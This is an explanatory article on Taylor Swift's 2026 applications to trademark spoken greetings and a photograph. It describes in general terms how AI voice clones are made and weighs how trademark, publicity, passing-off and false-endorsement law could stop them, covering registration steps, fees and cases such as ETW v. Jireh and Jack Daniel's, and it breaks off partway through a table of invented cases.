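# Taylor Swift's voice trademarks and how anyone can protect a voice from AI copying

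## What Taylor Swift filed and why a voice is hard to protect

In 2026 the American singer Taylor Swift applied to register her own spoken greeting as a trademark, first in the United States and then in the European Union. A trademark is a sign that tells buyers which business a product or service comes from. It is usually a name or a logo, but it can also be a sound. Gerben Law's *Taylor Swift Moves to Trademark Her Voice and Image* gives Netflix's "tu-dum" and the NBC chimes as familiar examples. Registering a celebrity's speaking voice is much more unusual. Most of the press saw the applications as a defense against voice clones, which are synthetic speech or singing from an AI model that sounds like a particular real person. People who aren't famous face the same copying, usually without a brand to register or a lawyer to help, and their voices are harder to protect.

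### The applications

Swift's company, TAS Rights Management of Nashville, filed three applications with the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) on 24 April 2026. Two are for sound marks (trademarks that consist of a sound) of Swift saying "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" and "Hey, it's Taylor". The third is for a photograph. The filing describes Swift standing on a pink stage with a pink guitar, in an iridescent bodysuit and silver boots, in front of a multicolored microphone (Sherman, 2026, *Taylor Swift files new trademark applications*, Associated Press). The outfit is from the "Lover" part of her Eras Tour concerts (Schliep, 2026, *Look What You Made Her Do*). The law firm Quarles prints the picture with the serial number 99/784,977 in *Taylor Swift’s Trademark Filings for Her Voice and Image*.

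Each of the two audio applications covers only the opening phrase of a clip, although news reports often said Swift wanted to register the clips themselves. The rest of the clip is part of the specimen, the example of real commercial use that an applicant gives the trademark office. Three lawyers at the firm Reed Smith explain this in Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift’s ‘Bad Blood’ With AI Proves Sound Trademarks’ Rise* (2026). Both specimens are advertisements for the album *The Life of a Showgirl*. In one, according to the Reuters text in Interaksyon's *Taylor Swift files to trademark her voice, likeness*, Swift introduces herself by her full name and sends listeners to Amazon Music Unlimited. In the other, she says that the album is out on October 3 and, as Cross transcribes it in *This is the future*, asks people to save it in advance on Spotify. That date was in 2025, so she must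 have recorded the second clip, as ordinary album promotion, more than six months before her company filed it as evidence for a trademark.

Some early coverage confused applying for a trademark with registering one. Sherman wrote that all three applications "have been approved" and, in the same sentence, that they were awaiting an examining attorney. They could not have been registered, because nobody at the trademark office had examined them yet. On 1 June the Reed Smith lawyers still described the filings as pending.

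A second wave of articles in July covered the April applications, not a new filing. iProfesional's *El contraataque de Taylor Swift para frenar a la inteligencia artificial* (2026), published in Argentina on 3 July, lists the same two phrases and the same photograph. It also warns that anyone who profits from her look online will face severe legal consequences, which overstates the effect of a pending application. Four days later, TechRadar's *Your voice can be cloned in minutes using AI* began with the filings and asked what rights the rest of us have. The next application reported in the press came on 6 October, when TAS Rights Management applied to the EU's trademark office, the EUIPO, for "Hey, it's Taylor Swift", according to the news agency text in Metro Puerto Rico's *Taylor Swift solicita registrar su voz en Europa* (2026).

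### What Swift has said and what others inferred

The widely reported explanation that Swift filed the applications to protect herself from AI came from Josh Gerben, a trademark attorney, not from Swift. Gerben noticed the filings and wrote about them on Monday 27 April. The applications name a different attorney, Rebecca Liebowitz of the firm Venable. In his post for Gerben Law, he called the filings "specifically designed to protect Taylor from threats posed by artificial intelligence". He stated this as fact but cited no conversation with Swift or her lawyers. Sherman properly reported it as one expert's theory, and got no immediate reply from Swift's representative or from Liebowitz. Reuters got no reply either. Other outlets attributed the explanation to Swift herself. The Brussels Times' *Taylor Swift moves to trademark her voice amid concerns over AI*, for example, describes her as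 "citing concerns" about AI-generated content.

There are reasons to be cautious about the theory. Gerben's firm sells trademark work, and his post ends with an invitation to hire it. Swift's business had also long been registering trademarks before voice clones were a worry. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that even the names of her three cats are trademarks for official merchandise. Registering a catchphrase from her album advertisements could be part of the same habit.

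Still, Gerben is probably right. A few months earlier, the actor Matthew McConaughey had obtained eight US trademarks, including one for the sound of his line "Alright, alright, alright". His lawyers did explain their reasons, telling *Variety* that they wanted to guard his voice and likeness against unauthorized AI use and help him develop new business with AI. Swift's applications follow the same pattern. She had also faced more unauthorized AI use of her voice or likeness than almost anyone.

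Several kinds of fakes preceded her filings. In 2024 sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of her spread widely online, and Zampano (2026), in *Italy’s Meloni follows pop stars in seeking to trademark her voice*, counts her among that year's most prominent targets. During that year's presidential campaign, fabricated images showed her endorsing Donald Trump, who reposted the false endorsement as genuine. Cross recalls a scam that used a fake Swift to promote cookware. The trademark filing service Trademark Engine adds that Meta's chatbots depicted her without permission. The two fakes with firm dates were both pictures, which a registered greeting would not have helped her fight, so it makes sense that her company filed a photograph alongside the sounds.

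Swift has spoken about AI several times. After the false endorsement, she wrote on social media that it had stirred her fears about AI and the danger of spreading false information (iProfesional quotes the post in Spanish). She was more cheerful at an online press conference for the Golden Globes in November 2026, where she praised recent albums by Rosalía and Olivia Dean and said that human beings were "still winning" at making music (Galindo, 2026, *Taylor Swift Says Humans Are 'Still Winning' at Making Music*).

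Her fullest remarks came in a conversation with the actress Julia Roberts for *The Hollywood Reporter*, which Stern (2026), in *Taylor Swift's 'THR' Interview*, dates to 2 December. Giella, in *Taylor Swift Wants to Protect Her Music From AI*, quotes her as saying "I’ll do whatever I need to protect my music" from reuse by AI or by other people. She said artists have to keep finding ways to defend their music and voices, and to defend themselves against "words we never said", and she compared the effort to whack-a-mole. She also said "we still need guardrails and gatekeeping". One of her examples was her July wedding to the football player Travis Kelce. Inquisitr's *Taylor Swift cites fake pictures of Travis Kelce wedding* (2026) reports that AI-made pictures of it had circulated.

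The remarks that Giella quotes show that by December Swift was worried about false speech as well as copied songs, which fits Gerben's guess in April. But none of them mentions a trademark, so they can't show why her company chose that legal tool.

### How a model copies a voice

Before anyone uploads a celebrity's interview to clone the voice in it, a developer has already trained a model on recordings of many speakers, usually with transcripts, until the model can predict how a given line of text should sound. The model also learns how speakers differ in pitch, vowel sounds, accent and pace. This general training is the expensive part, but the developer can do it once and users can then copy many voices with the same model.

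To copy a particular person's voice, the user supplies a sample of that person talking. The model reduces the sample to a set of numbers, called a speaker embedding, that captures the traits of the voice and largely leaves out the words. The user then types a new text. The model predicts how that voice would sound reading the text, and a last component turns the prediction into audio. Some systems have no separate embedding and instead generate the new speech as a continuation of the sample. Others adjust the model itself to fit one speaker, which takes more audio and tends to give a closer match. For a song, the user can supply somebody else's singing instead of a text, and the system replaces the singer's voice while keeping the tune and timing.

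The sample can be short because the model has already learned how speech works in general, so the sample only has to show how one person's voice differs from the average. According to TechRadar, tools in 2026 need "just a few minutes of audio". It mentions ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Suno, which makes music, as companies that have made AI audio easily accessible. The figure is a journalist's round number, and a rough likeness takes less audio. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described a system called VALL-E that could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording.

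The exact amount of audio needed to copy a voice hardly matters for Swift, since two decades of her albums and interviews are easy to find online, but it matters a good deal for everyone else. One podcast appearance or a wedding speech posted online can supply a few minutes of audio, and a voicemail greeting can supply three seconds.

### Why copyright misses a clone

Musicians have traditionally relied on copyright, and few are in a stronger position to do so than Swift. An album track normally involves two copyrights, one covering the song's melody and words and the other covering the sound recording, meaning the actual recorded sounds. Swift writes songs as well as singing them, and in May 2025 she bought the master recordings of her first six albums from the investment firm Shamrock Capital, as Giella recounts.

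Suppose a stranger writes an advertisement for saucepans and has a clone of Swift's voice read it aloud. Listeners would believe that Swift was speaking, yet the advertisement contains neither of the things she owns. It uses none of her songs, since the stranger wrote the words and there is no melody, and none of her recordings, since the model generated the sound from scratch. She could sue if the clone sang one of her songs or if one of her tracks played in the background, but her claim would then rest on the song or the recording, not on her voice.

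Under section 114(b) of the U.S. Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording has no claim against a new recording that consists entirely of independently made sounds, even if those sounds imitate the original. This rule gives other people a good deal of room to imitate Swift, but she has also benefited from it. Before she bought her old masters, she re-recorded several of the albums, and the companies that owned the earlier versions could not use their copyright in those recordings to stop her from singing the songs again in much the same way.

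Copyright might offer a claim over the training itself, because a developer who trains a model on albums makes copies of them. Edina Harbinja, who teaches law at the University of Birmingham, told TechRadar that such a claim is hard to bring. Owners often don't know whether a developer used their recordings, and they may not know where the training took place or whether anyone made a legally relevant copy in a country where they could sue. Andres Guadamuz, of the University of Sussex, sees "no good legal recourse" in Britain for a person whose voice is used to train an AI, particularly if whoever used it had lawful access to the recording. A claim over training would also still be about recordings, and a person whose voice was cloned from a voicemail greeting may not have a recording worth suing over.

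Harbinja describes the problem as a gap between "laws protecting works and laws protecting persons". Copyright protects works, but a voice is something a person has and can use to create works, not a work itself.

### The other rights in play

People who want to stop a voice clone therefore mostly turn to four other kinds of right, and the saucepan advertisement is a convenient test case for each.

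Swift has chosen trademark law. According to the Reed Smith lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government, a trademark can be any word, phrase, symbol or design that identifies the source of particular goods or services. Its owner can object to confusingly similar signs as well as identical ones, and the main test of infringement is whether buyers would probably mistake the source or sponsor of the product. Gerben Law sees this flexibility as the whole attraction, because a clone rarely repeats an existing recording exactly. But Swift has applied to register a greeting of three or four words, and lawyers disagree about whether a registration would cover the saucepan advertisement if it never uses the greeting. A trademark must also be used in trade, so someone who sells nothing under their own voice has no specimen to submit.

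A right of publicity is a right under US state law to control the commercial use of one's identity, which in many states includes the voice. It fits the saucepan case much more closely because it concerns the person and doesn't depend on a set phrase. Its weakness is that each state defines the right differently, and Congress has not enacted a general federal version.

British law has no such right. "You don't own your own voice," Guadamuz told TechRadar. A celebrity's nearest substitute is passing off, a claim against a misrepresentation that harms the goodwill of a person or business, which is roughly the reputation that brings in customers. Swift plainly has goodwill and could argue that the advertisement falsely presents her as the saucepan maker's partner. A schoolteacher whose cloned voice read the same script would struggle to show any. Guadamuz adds that courts have applied passing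 off to images more often than to voices.

A personality right protects a person's name, image or voice on the basis of dignity and autonomy, as well as or instead of commercial value. The schoolteacher could rely on one without having sold anything, because the wrong is using a person's voice without consent, whatever the voice is worth. Harbinja prefers this approach to treating a voice as property, especially where an AI system simulates a person and does more than copy something marketable.

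## Registering a spoken phrase as a US trademark

Anyone can apply online to the USPTO to register a spoken phrase, for a basic fee of $350. The hard part is showing that the phrase works as a trademark, which means that customers who hear it know whose goods or services they are getting. Swift's two greetings are a useful example because her company has clearly used them in advertising, but an examiner could still refuse them.

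### Preparing the application

The applicant first chooses the exact words. An application can contain only one trademark, according to the USPTO's *Trademark fee information*, so Swift's company had to file separately for "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift". The Reed Smith lawyers who discussed her filings in Bloomberg Government recommend a short, distinctive phrase used consistently across promotions. Customers need some repetition to learn what a phrase stands for.

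The applicant then lists the goods or services that the phrase identifies. Trademark offices sort these into 45 numbered classes. The trademark lawyer Xavier Morales notes in Secure Your Trademark's *Taylor Swift’s AI Voice And Image Trademark Filings* that both of Swift's sound applications are in Class 41, which covers education and entertainment. The applications list services such as music information, news about the artist, and online audio and video that people can play but not download. Her company would have to add and pay for Class 9 to cover downloadable recordings and Class 25 to cover T-shirts.

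The next requirement is use in commerce, which means genuine trade that Congress can regulate, usually because it crosses state lines. For each class, an applicant who is already using the phrase states when they first used it anywhere and when they first used it in commerce. The wording of Swift's clips gives a rough idea of when her use began. The Spotify clip dates from before the album's release in October 2025. In the Amazon clip, she tells people they can already hear the album, which suggests that it ran after the release.

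Someone who hasn't yet used the phrase in commerce can file on a different basis, described in the USPTO's *Application based on intent to use your trademark in commerce*. They declare a genuine intention to use the phrase, and the office examines the application as usual but won't register the mark until they prove they have begun using it. They have six months to do so after the office allows the mark, and they can pay for extensions of up to 30 more months.

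Instead of a drawing, the applicant submits a recording and a written description of the sound, including any words. For example, in 2019 the rapper Pitbull registered the sound of a man yelling "EEEEEEEYOOOOOO" in falsetto, with the "E" drawn out, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Taylor Swift and Her Mastermind Strategy of Using Trademark Law*. McConaughey's registration for "Alright, alright, alright" describes which syllables are higher and lower in pitch.

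The uploaded recording should contain only the mark. The specimen is a separate file that must include enough of the surrounding material for the examiner to hear how the phrase relates to the services. This is why Swift's specimens continue past the greeting into an album advertisement. Sellers of goods used to have more trouble providing specimens for sounds, because a sound can't be printed on packaging. In a 2023 case brought by the battery maker Duracell, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's panel of administrative judges, held that a sound played in a shop can count as a display associated with the goods.

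Swift's specimens may be weak because the clips direct listeners to Spotify and Amazon, while her applications cover online audio and related services from her own company. The examiner must find a direct association between the greeting and the services listed, and might reasonably ask for a clip that directs people to something her company provides. The company could easily supply one if it had another suitable recording in use when it applied.

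### Consent to register a name

An applicant who wants to register a phrase that names a living person needs that person's written consent. Section 2(c) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, sets this rule and also applies it to portraits and signatures. The Supreme Court upheld the consent requirement for names in 2024 in *Vidal v. Elster*, after a man tried to register "Trump too small" for T-shirts.

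The rule applies to Swift too, because the applicant is her company, a separate legal person. Quarles notes that the company filed the voice clip with her express consent. People who apply in their own names and sign the form themselves give consent by signing. Anyone who leaves out a required consent pays an extra $100 per class, according to the USPTO's *Additional fees for trademark applications*, and still has to supply it.

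Section 2(c) gives people some protection against strangers who try to register their names, but it doesn't mention voices. If a stranger applied to register a cloned voice speaking a catchphrase with no name in it, the section would not require the consent of the person whose voice was cloned. Section 2(a) does bar marks that falsely suggest a connection with a person. But both provisions depend on the public recognizing the person, so they are of little use to somebody unknown.

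### What it costs

The USPTO charges a basic fee of $350 per class of goods or services if the applicant provides all the required information and picks descriptions from the office's Trademark ID Manual. Using the free-text box instead adds $200 per class, even for text pasted from the manual. Very long descriptions add another $200 for each additional group of 1,000 characters. The law-firm fee table *USPTO Trademark Fees* lists the same charges as correct on 19 July 2026.

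| What the applicant pays for | One class | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic application | $350 | $1,050 |
| Application with custom descriptions in every class | $550 | $1,650 |
| Intent-to-use application, with later proof of use and no extensions | $500 | $1,500 |
| Basic application and upkeep through the first ten-year renewal | $1,325 | $3,975 |

The last row adds two fees per class: $325 for a declaration of continued use, due by the end of the sixth year, and $650 for renewal at ten years. At the basic rate, Swift's company would have paid $700 for its two sound applications. These sums exclude legal fees, which are likely to exceed the office's fees for an unusual mark such as a voice.

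The USPTO generally keeps the fee even if it refuses the application. Filing without surcharges keeps the fee lowest and can also save time. The USPTO's *Trademarks Data at a glance* reports that these applications are the most likely to be approved at the first review.

### What an examiner asks of a sound

After payment, the office assigns a serial number and the application waits for an examining attorney. One check that applies to every trademark is whether the mark is too close to somebody else's. An examiner refused Swift's application for the album title *The Life of a Showgirl* because of an earlier mark, "Confessions of a Showgirl". The office then suspended the application until it settles another pending "Showgirl" filing. Gerben IP's *Taylor Swift’s Trademark for ‘Life of a Showgirl’ Refused by USPTO* estimates that about 20% of all applications receive a similar refusal.

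A sound also has to be distinctive. The appeal board set out the approach in 1978, in a case about a radio station that wanted to register the sound of a ship's bell clock. An unusual sound can qualify straight away. If the sound is commonplace, the applicant has to prove that the public has learned to connect it with one source. According to the Reed Smith lawyers, the usual evidence is long use, advertising, media coverage and consumer recognition.

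It is hard to show that a greeting is distinctive. People say "Hey, it's" and their name whenever they phone a friend, just to identify themselves. The examiner has to decide whether listeners who hear Swift say it in an advertisement take it as a sign of her entertainment services or just as the way she starts talking. Fame is not the legal test, as Morales points out, so it isn't enough that almost everybody would recognize her. The office will look for actual use as a trademark.

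The trademark office could reasonably refuse registration. The phrase is everyday speech, and both specimens advertise the same album, which is weak evidence that the phrase has long served as a brand. *Alright, Alright, Alright* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) says it is "far from settled" that a person's voice or image can identify the source of a product at all.

I still expect the full-name greeting to be registered, since Swift's name is already a trademark and adding an ordinary greeting doesn't make it less recognizable. "Hey, it's Taylor" is harder to register because many people are called Taylor. If the examiner approves a phrase because of the name, though, the registration will be little evidence that her voice is distinctive. The Reed Smith lawyers also think the marks would be more vulnerable to challenges after registration than to refusal by the examiner.

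The examiner also has to check that the sound isn't functional, meaning part of what the customer is buying. The lawyers say a film's tagline can probably be a trademark because it promotes the film, while a line of dialogue heard only in the film is less likely to qualify. Swift's greetings introduce advertisements and aren't part of her songs, so functionality shouldn't be an obstacle for her.

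### From examination to registration

The USPTO's *Application based on use of your trademark in commerce* describes the remaining stages. The examiner approves the mark for publication or, if there is a problem, sends a letter called an office action. The applicant has three months to answer and can pay for one three-month extension. An applicant who misses the deadline loses the application but can file a $250 petition to revive it. If the answer doesn't persuade the examiner, the refusal becomes final and the applicant can appeal to the board.

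About a month after approving a mark, the office publishes it in its weekly *Official Gazette*. Anyone who believes the registration would harm their business then has 30 days to oppose it before the mark can be registered. An opposition works much like a lawsuit, except that the appeal board decides it instead of a court.

Swift's company has used this stage against another applicant. In May 2025 the bedding company Cathay Home applied to register a new logo for its Swift Home brand, having used an earlier logo for more than a decade. Swift's company opposed the new logo on 11 February 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates, because its lettering looked too much like her signature. Cathay Home abandoned the application. Another performer called Taylor could likewise oppose the registration of "Hey, it's Taylor".

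If nobody opposes the mark, the office normally registers it within about three months of publication. The office also registers the mark if an opposition fails. The owner must later file evidence that the mark is still in use, or the office will cancel the registration.

The newest official waiting times are in the USPTO's alert *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing* (5 May 2026). In the six months to the end of March 2026, applicants waited an average of 4.45 months for an examiner's first response and 10.03 months for a final outcome. The office's step-by-step guide still gives six to nine months for the first response, which looks out of date. The ten-month average includes abandoned applications, and the office's usual measure leaves out those that it suspended or that went to proceedings before the board, so a contested application can take much longer.

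### Where Swift's applications stand

Swift's US applications are still pending, according to the latest published accounts. *A new era of protection* (Abramovitch, Chernyak and colleagues, 2026) described them as pending on 12 August. *Julia Louis-Dreyfus Files 4 Trademarks to Fight AI Infringement* (Gerben, 2026) still referred to Swift's "trademark filings" on 23 November. Gerben, the lawyer who first noticed the filings in April, would have had good reason to mention a registration.

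At the average pace, an application filed on 24 April would get its first response in early September 2026 and a final outcome in late February 2027. Even if an examiner had approved the greetings in September, publication and the opposition period would probably have delayed registration until around the new year. Anyone can check an application's status for free in the USPTO's Trademark Status and Document Retrieval system using its serial number, such as 99/784,977 for the photograph.

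The mistaken reports probably began with the USPTO's wording. Its database describes an application that arrives with the minimum information as "accepted", which means only that an examiner can look at it in due course. Sherman probably got the word "approved" from this in April. Newsweek Japan went further in June with the headline *テイラー・スウィフトが自身の「声と写真」を商標登録…AI時代の無法地帯に挑む*, which said that Swift had registered her voice and photograph, though the article itself correctly said that she had applied.

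### McConaughey, Richie and later filings

McConaughey is further along than Swift because his eight trademarks are registered, including one from late 2025 for "Alright, alright, alright." The phrase is an ordinary word said three times, with no name in it, but the public has associated it with him since he first said it in the 1993 film *Dazed and Confused*. Swift's greetings are much newer and rely on her name rather than on decades of recognition.

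His success shows that the USPTO will register a celebrity's spoken phrase. But examiners decide each application on its own evidence, so earlier registrations don't oblige them to register Swift's.

The singer Lionel Richie has probably chosen a harder route than either of them. On 11 June 2026 he filed four applications for recordings of himself singing the choruses of "Hello", "All Night Long (All Night)", "Easy" and "Say You, Say Me" (Varvaris, 2026, *Lionel Richie Files To Trademark His Voice & Choruses Of Hit Singles*, citing *Billboard*). Abramovitch and colleagues, however, describe one of the four, "Easy like Sunday morning", as a spoken phrase.

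The fame of the choruses may not help Richie much. People who hear the chorus of "Hello" are usually listening to the song itself, so the chorus seems more like the product than a label on it, as with the film dialogue in the Reed Smith lawyers' example. To succeed, he will have to show that customers also treat the choruses as a sign of who is offering particular goods or services. At the average pace, he would have had a first response in late October and could expect a final outcome in April 2027.

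Two other filings are closer to Swift's. Later in June, the Backstreet Boys' company applied for the spoken words "hi, we're the Backstreet Boys". On 20 November the actress Julia Louis-Dreyfus applied for a recording in which she gives her name and introduces her podcast, *Wiser Than Me*. Hers may be the best designed of the group, since listeners learn from it whose show is starting. She also applied for her image and for scenes from *Seinfeld* and *Veep*. Trademark law wasn't designed to give actors ownership of memorable performances, and Gerben expects the scenes to run into significant legal problems.

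### People who sell nothing under their voice

Moreno (2026) reports in *USPTO's Squires Sees TMs As Key Tool Against AI Deepfakes* that the USPTO's director, John Squires, presented trademarks in February as one of the most practical tools against AI deepfakes. He was more careful in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office to bring trademark and brand protection education*, a USPTO announcement about outreach at the NFL Draft. There he spoke of teaching people the basics so that they can judge for themselves "whether a federal trademark application makes sense for them".

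Most people can't register a spoken phrase as a trademark because they don't use one in commerce. A schoolteacher worried about voice clones can fill in the same form as Swift's company, but she has no services to list and no specimen to upload, however recognizable her voice is. Her voicemail greeting wouldn't count, because it tells callers whose phone they have reached and doesn't identify anything she offers to the public.

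Filing on the basis that she intends to use the phrase only postpones the requirement to use it in trade. She would need a genuine plan to trade under it, and wanting to stop other people from copying her voice isn't one. She also can't invent a business just to qualify, because applicants sign a declaration that their statements are true, and a registration obtained without real use can be cancelled.

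The answer changes if she offers something under her voice. For example, if she sold recorded maths lessons to families in several states and opened each one with the same distinctive sentence, she could apply in Class 41, as Swift did, and upload the start of a lesson as her specimen. She wouldn't need to be famous. Morales suggests that a small business keep dated captures of its website, advertising and sales records, and customer comments that show the sound working as a brand. He also warns that it may be too early to apply if the sound has appeared only once.

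She would also have to keep selling the lessons. If she stopped selling them and using the sentence, she could not truthfully file the declaration due by the end of the sixth year, and the USPTO would cancel the registration even if people were still cloning her voice.

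## What a registered phrase can stop and what it cannot

No court has yet applied a trademark on a spoken phrase to an AI voice clone. On 23 November 2026, Gerben wrote that courts had not decided whether a registration for one sentence covers the same voice saying a different one. The law firm Stradley Ronon notes that none of the recent celebrity marks has been tested in court, against AI or anything else.

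A major new lawsuit may not settle the question either. On 6 November, Elvis Presley's estate and other rights holders sued the AI music generator Suno in California. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they rely on copyright and on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a state law against unauthorized imitations of performers. For now, anyone predicting what Swift's greetings could stop has to work from older cases, including one about a golfer and one about a dog toy.

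### What the owner has to prove

An owner who sues for infringement has to show that the mark is valid, that the other side used it or something like it in trade, and that buyers would probably be confused. Each of these is somewhat harder to prove when the mark is a voice.

A defendant can challenge the validity of a registered mark, for instance by repeating the earlier objection that Swift's greeting is just everyday speech. If a court agreed, it could cancel the registration, and her infringement claim would fail.

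The use must also be connected with selling or advertising goods or services. A fake advertisement easily meets this requirement, but many harmful clones don't. Fortune (2026) counts fabricated political messages among the Swift fakes, and the people who made them may have had nothing to sell. The same goes for a teenager who clones a classmate's voice to humiliate her.

To decide whether buyers would be confused, courts consider how similar the two marks are, how closely related the goods or services are, how strong the owner's mark is, how carefully people buy such things, and whether anyone has actually been misled. It is enough for listeners to believe that Swift agreed to promote a brand of saucepans, even if they don't think she makes them.

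Swift would have an easier case against the advertiser than against the AI platforms, though Gerben ended his April post for Gerben Law by looking forward to the day she takes on the platforms. A company that supplies a cloning tool doesn't normally use her greeting to sell it, so she would usually have to show that the company encouraged the infringement or kept serving a customer it knew was infringing.

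### Dilution and false endorsement

The owner of a famous mark can also sue for dilution, which doesn't require confusion. Dilution covers uses that damage the mark's reputation or weaken its link with a single owner. For example, if a clone of Swift's voice said her greeting at the start of a pornographic video sold online, a dilution claim wouldn't require anyone to believe that she had made the video.

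The fame requirement is hard to meet because the general public across the United States must recognize the mark as a sign of where goods or services come from. In a conversation about McConaughey's registrations, the lawyers Hintz and Sterba stress that the fame must belong to the mark, not the person. Almost everyone in the country has heard of Taylor Swift, but far fewer would think of "Hey, it's Taylor" as a brand. Her name, which is already a trademark, is a much better basis for this claim.

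False endorsement is the more useful claim for Swift, and she could bring it today without any registration. The claim comes from section 43(a) of the Lanham Act and in effect treats a person's identity as the trademark. In *ETW Corp. v. Jireh Publishing, Inc.* (2003), a case about the golfer Tiger Woods, the Sixth Circuit said false endorsement occurs when someone connects a celebrity's identity with a product in a way that is likely to mislead consumers about the celebrity's sponsorship or approval.

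Courts accepted that this could include a voice long before AI could copy one. In 1992 the singer Tom Waits won an appeals court ruling against Frito-Lay, which had hired an imitator to sing like him in a radio commercial for Doritos. Bette Midler had won a similar case against Ford four years earlier, but under California law. Waits hadn't registered his voice, and he didn't need to show that the commercial used any particular phrase of his.

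This claim is much the same whether the advertiser hires an imitator or uses a clone. In *Much Ado About McConaughey*, Buckland and Chelliah (2026) therefore find the excitement over McConaughey's registrations puzzling. They point out that he could already sue over an unregistered trademark or a false endorsement, and that state law gave him several other claims. The article appears on a website run by Jennifer Rothman, a University of Pennsylvania law professor. Buckland and Chelliah were her research assistants, so the article isn't a statement of her own position.

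False endorsement claims are much less useful to people the public doesn't recognize, because a stranger's apparent approval doesn't persuade anyone to buy a product. Even people who earn their living by speaking can struggle. In 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed two voice actors' trademark-type claims against the AI voice company Lovo.

### What registration adds

Even if Swift can already sue, registration would help her, mainly by creating legal presumptions in her favor. The certificate counts as evidence that the mark is valid, that the registered owner owns it, and that the owner has the exclusive right to use it for the listed services. A defendant who disagrees must produce evidence to the contrary. Without a certificate, Swift would have to prove that the public treats her greeting as a trademark.

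These presumptions cover only what she registered. A certificate for a recording of "Hey, it's Taylor" is evidence that she owns that spoken phrase for entertainment services, but not that she owns every sentence anyone could generate in her voice.

Registration also gives the owner nationwide priority from the date of the application. The owner of an unregistered mark can usually enforce it only where customers know it. This hardly matters to Swift, who is known nationwide. It would matter more to a teacher who sells recorded maths lessons in three states. Registration would let her object to a later rival in the other 47 too, at least once she had real plans to sell there.

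The stronger remedies are of limited use against voice clones. The Reed Smith lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government mention statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss. But the Lanham Act offers these only against counterfeits, meaning copies practically indistinguishable from the registered mark that the seller uses for the same kinds of goods or services. A fake music channel that opened with a clone of the exact greeting might qualify, but the saucepan advertisement would not. The lawyers also mention that owners can record their marks with US Customs, which helps to stop shipments of physical goods such as fake handbags, but not digital files such as voice clones.

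Gerben Law argues that trademark claims make it easier to get an emergency court order and to recover more money from AI platforms. This is a fair argument for suing under federal trademark law, but a weak one for registering a phrase. Since 2020 the Lanham Act has required judges to presume that a trademark owner who is likely to win will suffer irreparable harm, which is usually the hardest thing to prove when seeking an emergency order. That presumption and the ordinary rules on recovering the other side's profits and the victim's losses also apply to false endorsement claims, which don't require registration.

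Outside court, the certificate may help with complaints to online platforms. A moderator can check a registration number in a minute, but can't easily decide whether a voice sounds enough like Swift to mislead the public. Gerben hopes AI companies will also build in controls once they know celebrities have registered voices or scenes. ArtistDirect's *Backstreet Boys File Sensory Trademark to Guard Against AI Voice Clones* (2026) quotes his warning, however, that platforms may act only on recordings "confusingly similar to the specific phrase that was registered".

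### Tiger Woods and the walking, talking trademark

The most relevant decision on whether a person can be a trademark concerned a painting of Tiger Woods. In 1998 the sports artist Rick Rush painted Woods's record-breaking victory at the 1997 Masters Tournament. Rush's publisher, Jireh, sold 250 large prints at $700 each and 5,000 smaller ones at $100 each. Woods's company, ETW, had registered his name as a trademark for art prints, among other things, but had never registered a picture of him. It still sued Jireh, claiming trademark rights in every image of Woods.

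The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in 2003. The court said ETW was asking it to treat Woods himself as "a walking, talking trademark". Many photographers and artists had made and sold images of him, so no reasonable buyer would assume that all of them came from Woods. The judges held that, as a general rule, a person's image or likeness can't function as a trademark.

The court left room for an exception, in which one particular picture might become a trademark if a business consistently used it on specific goods. It cited an earlier case in which a judge refused to give Elvis Presley's estate rights in his image generally, but thought that one picture used repeatedly to advertise his shows could probably qualify.

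Swift's applications fit this exception well, since each covers one picture or recording. But if she later argues that a registration for three words covers everything a clone might say, her claim would look a lot like ETW's claim to every picture of Woods. A federal judge in Nashville, where her company is based, would have to follow the Sixth Circuit's decision against ETW.

Her lawyers could answer that voices are different from images. Anyone in the crowd could photograph Woods, but until recently a recording that sounded exactly like Swift was almost always of her, so listeners had better reason to treat the sound of her voice as a sign that she was involved. This argument gets weaker as clones become common, because people who expect fakes will stop assuming she was involved. And even an authentic recording of her often comes from a broadcaster or a fan instead of her company.

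Judge Eric Clay dissented from the decision and would have let a jury decide the trademark issue, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003). Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the decision. Buckland and Chelliah say that other courts, the trademark office and some scholars have been more willing to treat personal likenesses as trademarks. Models and performers have often registered images of themselves for endorsement or entertainment services.

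### Jack Daniel's and the limits of a joke

Free speech is the other obstacle for celebrities who want to stop clones. Many American courts apply the Rogers test when somebody uses a trademark in an artistic work. The test is named after the dancer and actress Ginger Rogers, who sued over *Ginger and Fred*, a film about two fictional Italian performers. The trademark owner loses unless the use has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. Mattel lost a case over the pop song "Barbie Girl" under this test in 2002, and Tiger Woods's false endorsement claim failed for much the same reason a year later.

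The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023) narrowed the Rogers test. VIP sold a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, with "Bad Spaniels" in place of the brand name and a joke about dog mess on the label. A lower court had treated the toy as an expressive work because it was funny. But the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Rogers test doesn't apply when somebody uses another company's mark as a trademark for their own goods. VIP had admitted using "Bad Spaniels" that way, so the lower courts had to apply the ordinary test of whether the toy was likely to confuse buyers.

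The joke could still count in VIP's favor at that stage, since people who get a parody are less likely to think the original company made it. In January 2025 the trial court found confusion unlikely for this reason, but also found that the toy harmed the whiskey's reputation. So a parodist who uses a famous mark to brand a product can be liable for dilution even if buyers are unlikely to be confused.

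The justices took no position on whether the Rogers test is right in the cases it still covers. After this decision, the legal risk of using the greeting in a voice clone depends mainly on what the speaker uses it for. A comedian who uses it in one sketch is much safer than one who opens every podcast episode with it, because the podcaster may be using it as a brand.

### Four invented cases

The following cases are invented. In each one, the trademark office has registered both of Swift's greetings for the entertainment services in her applications, and someone in the United States has convincingly cloned her voice without permission.

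| What the clone does | Claim based on the registered greeting | False endorsement claim |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Hey, it's Taylor" in a cookware advertisement | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
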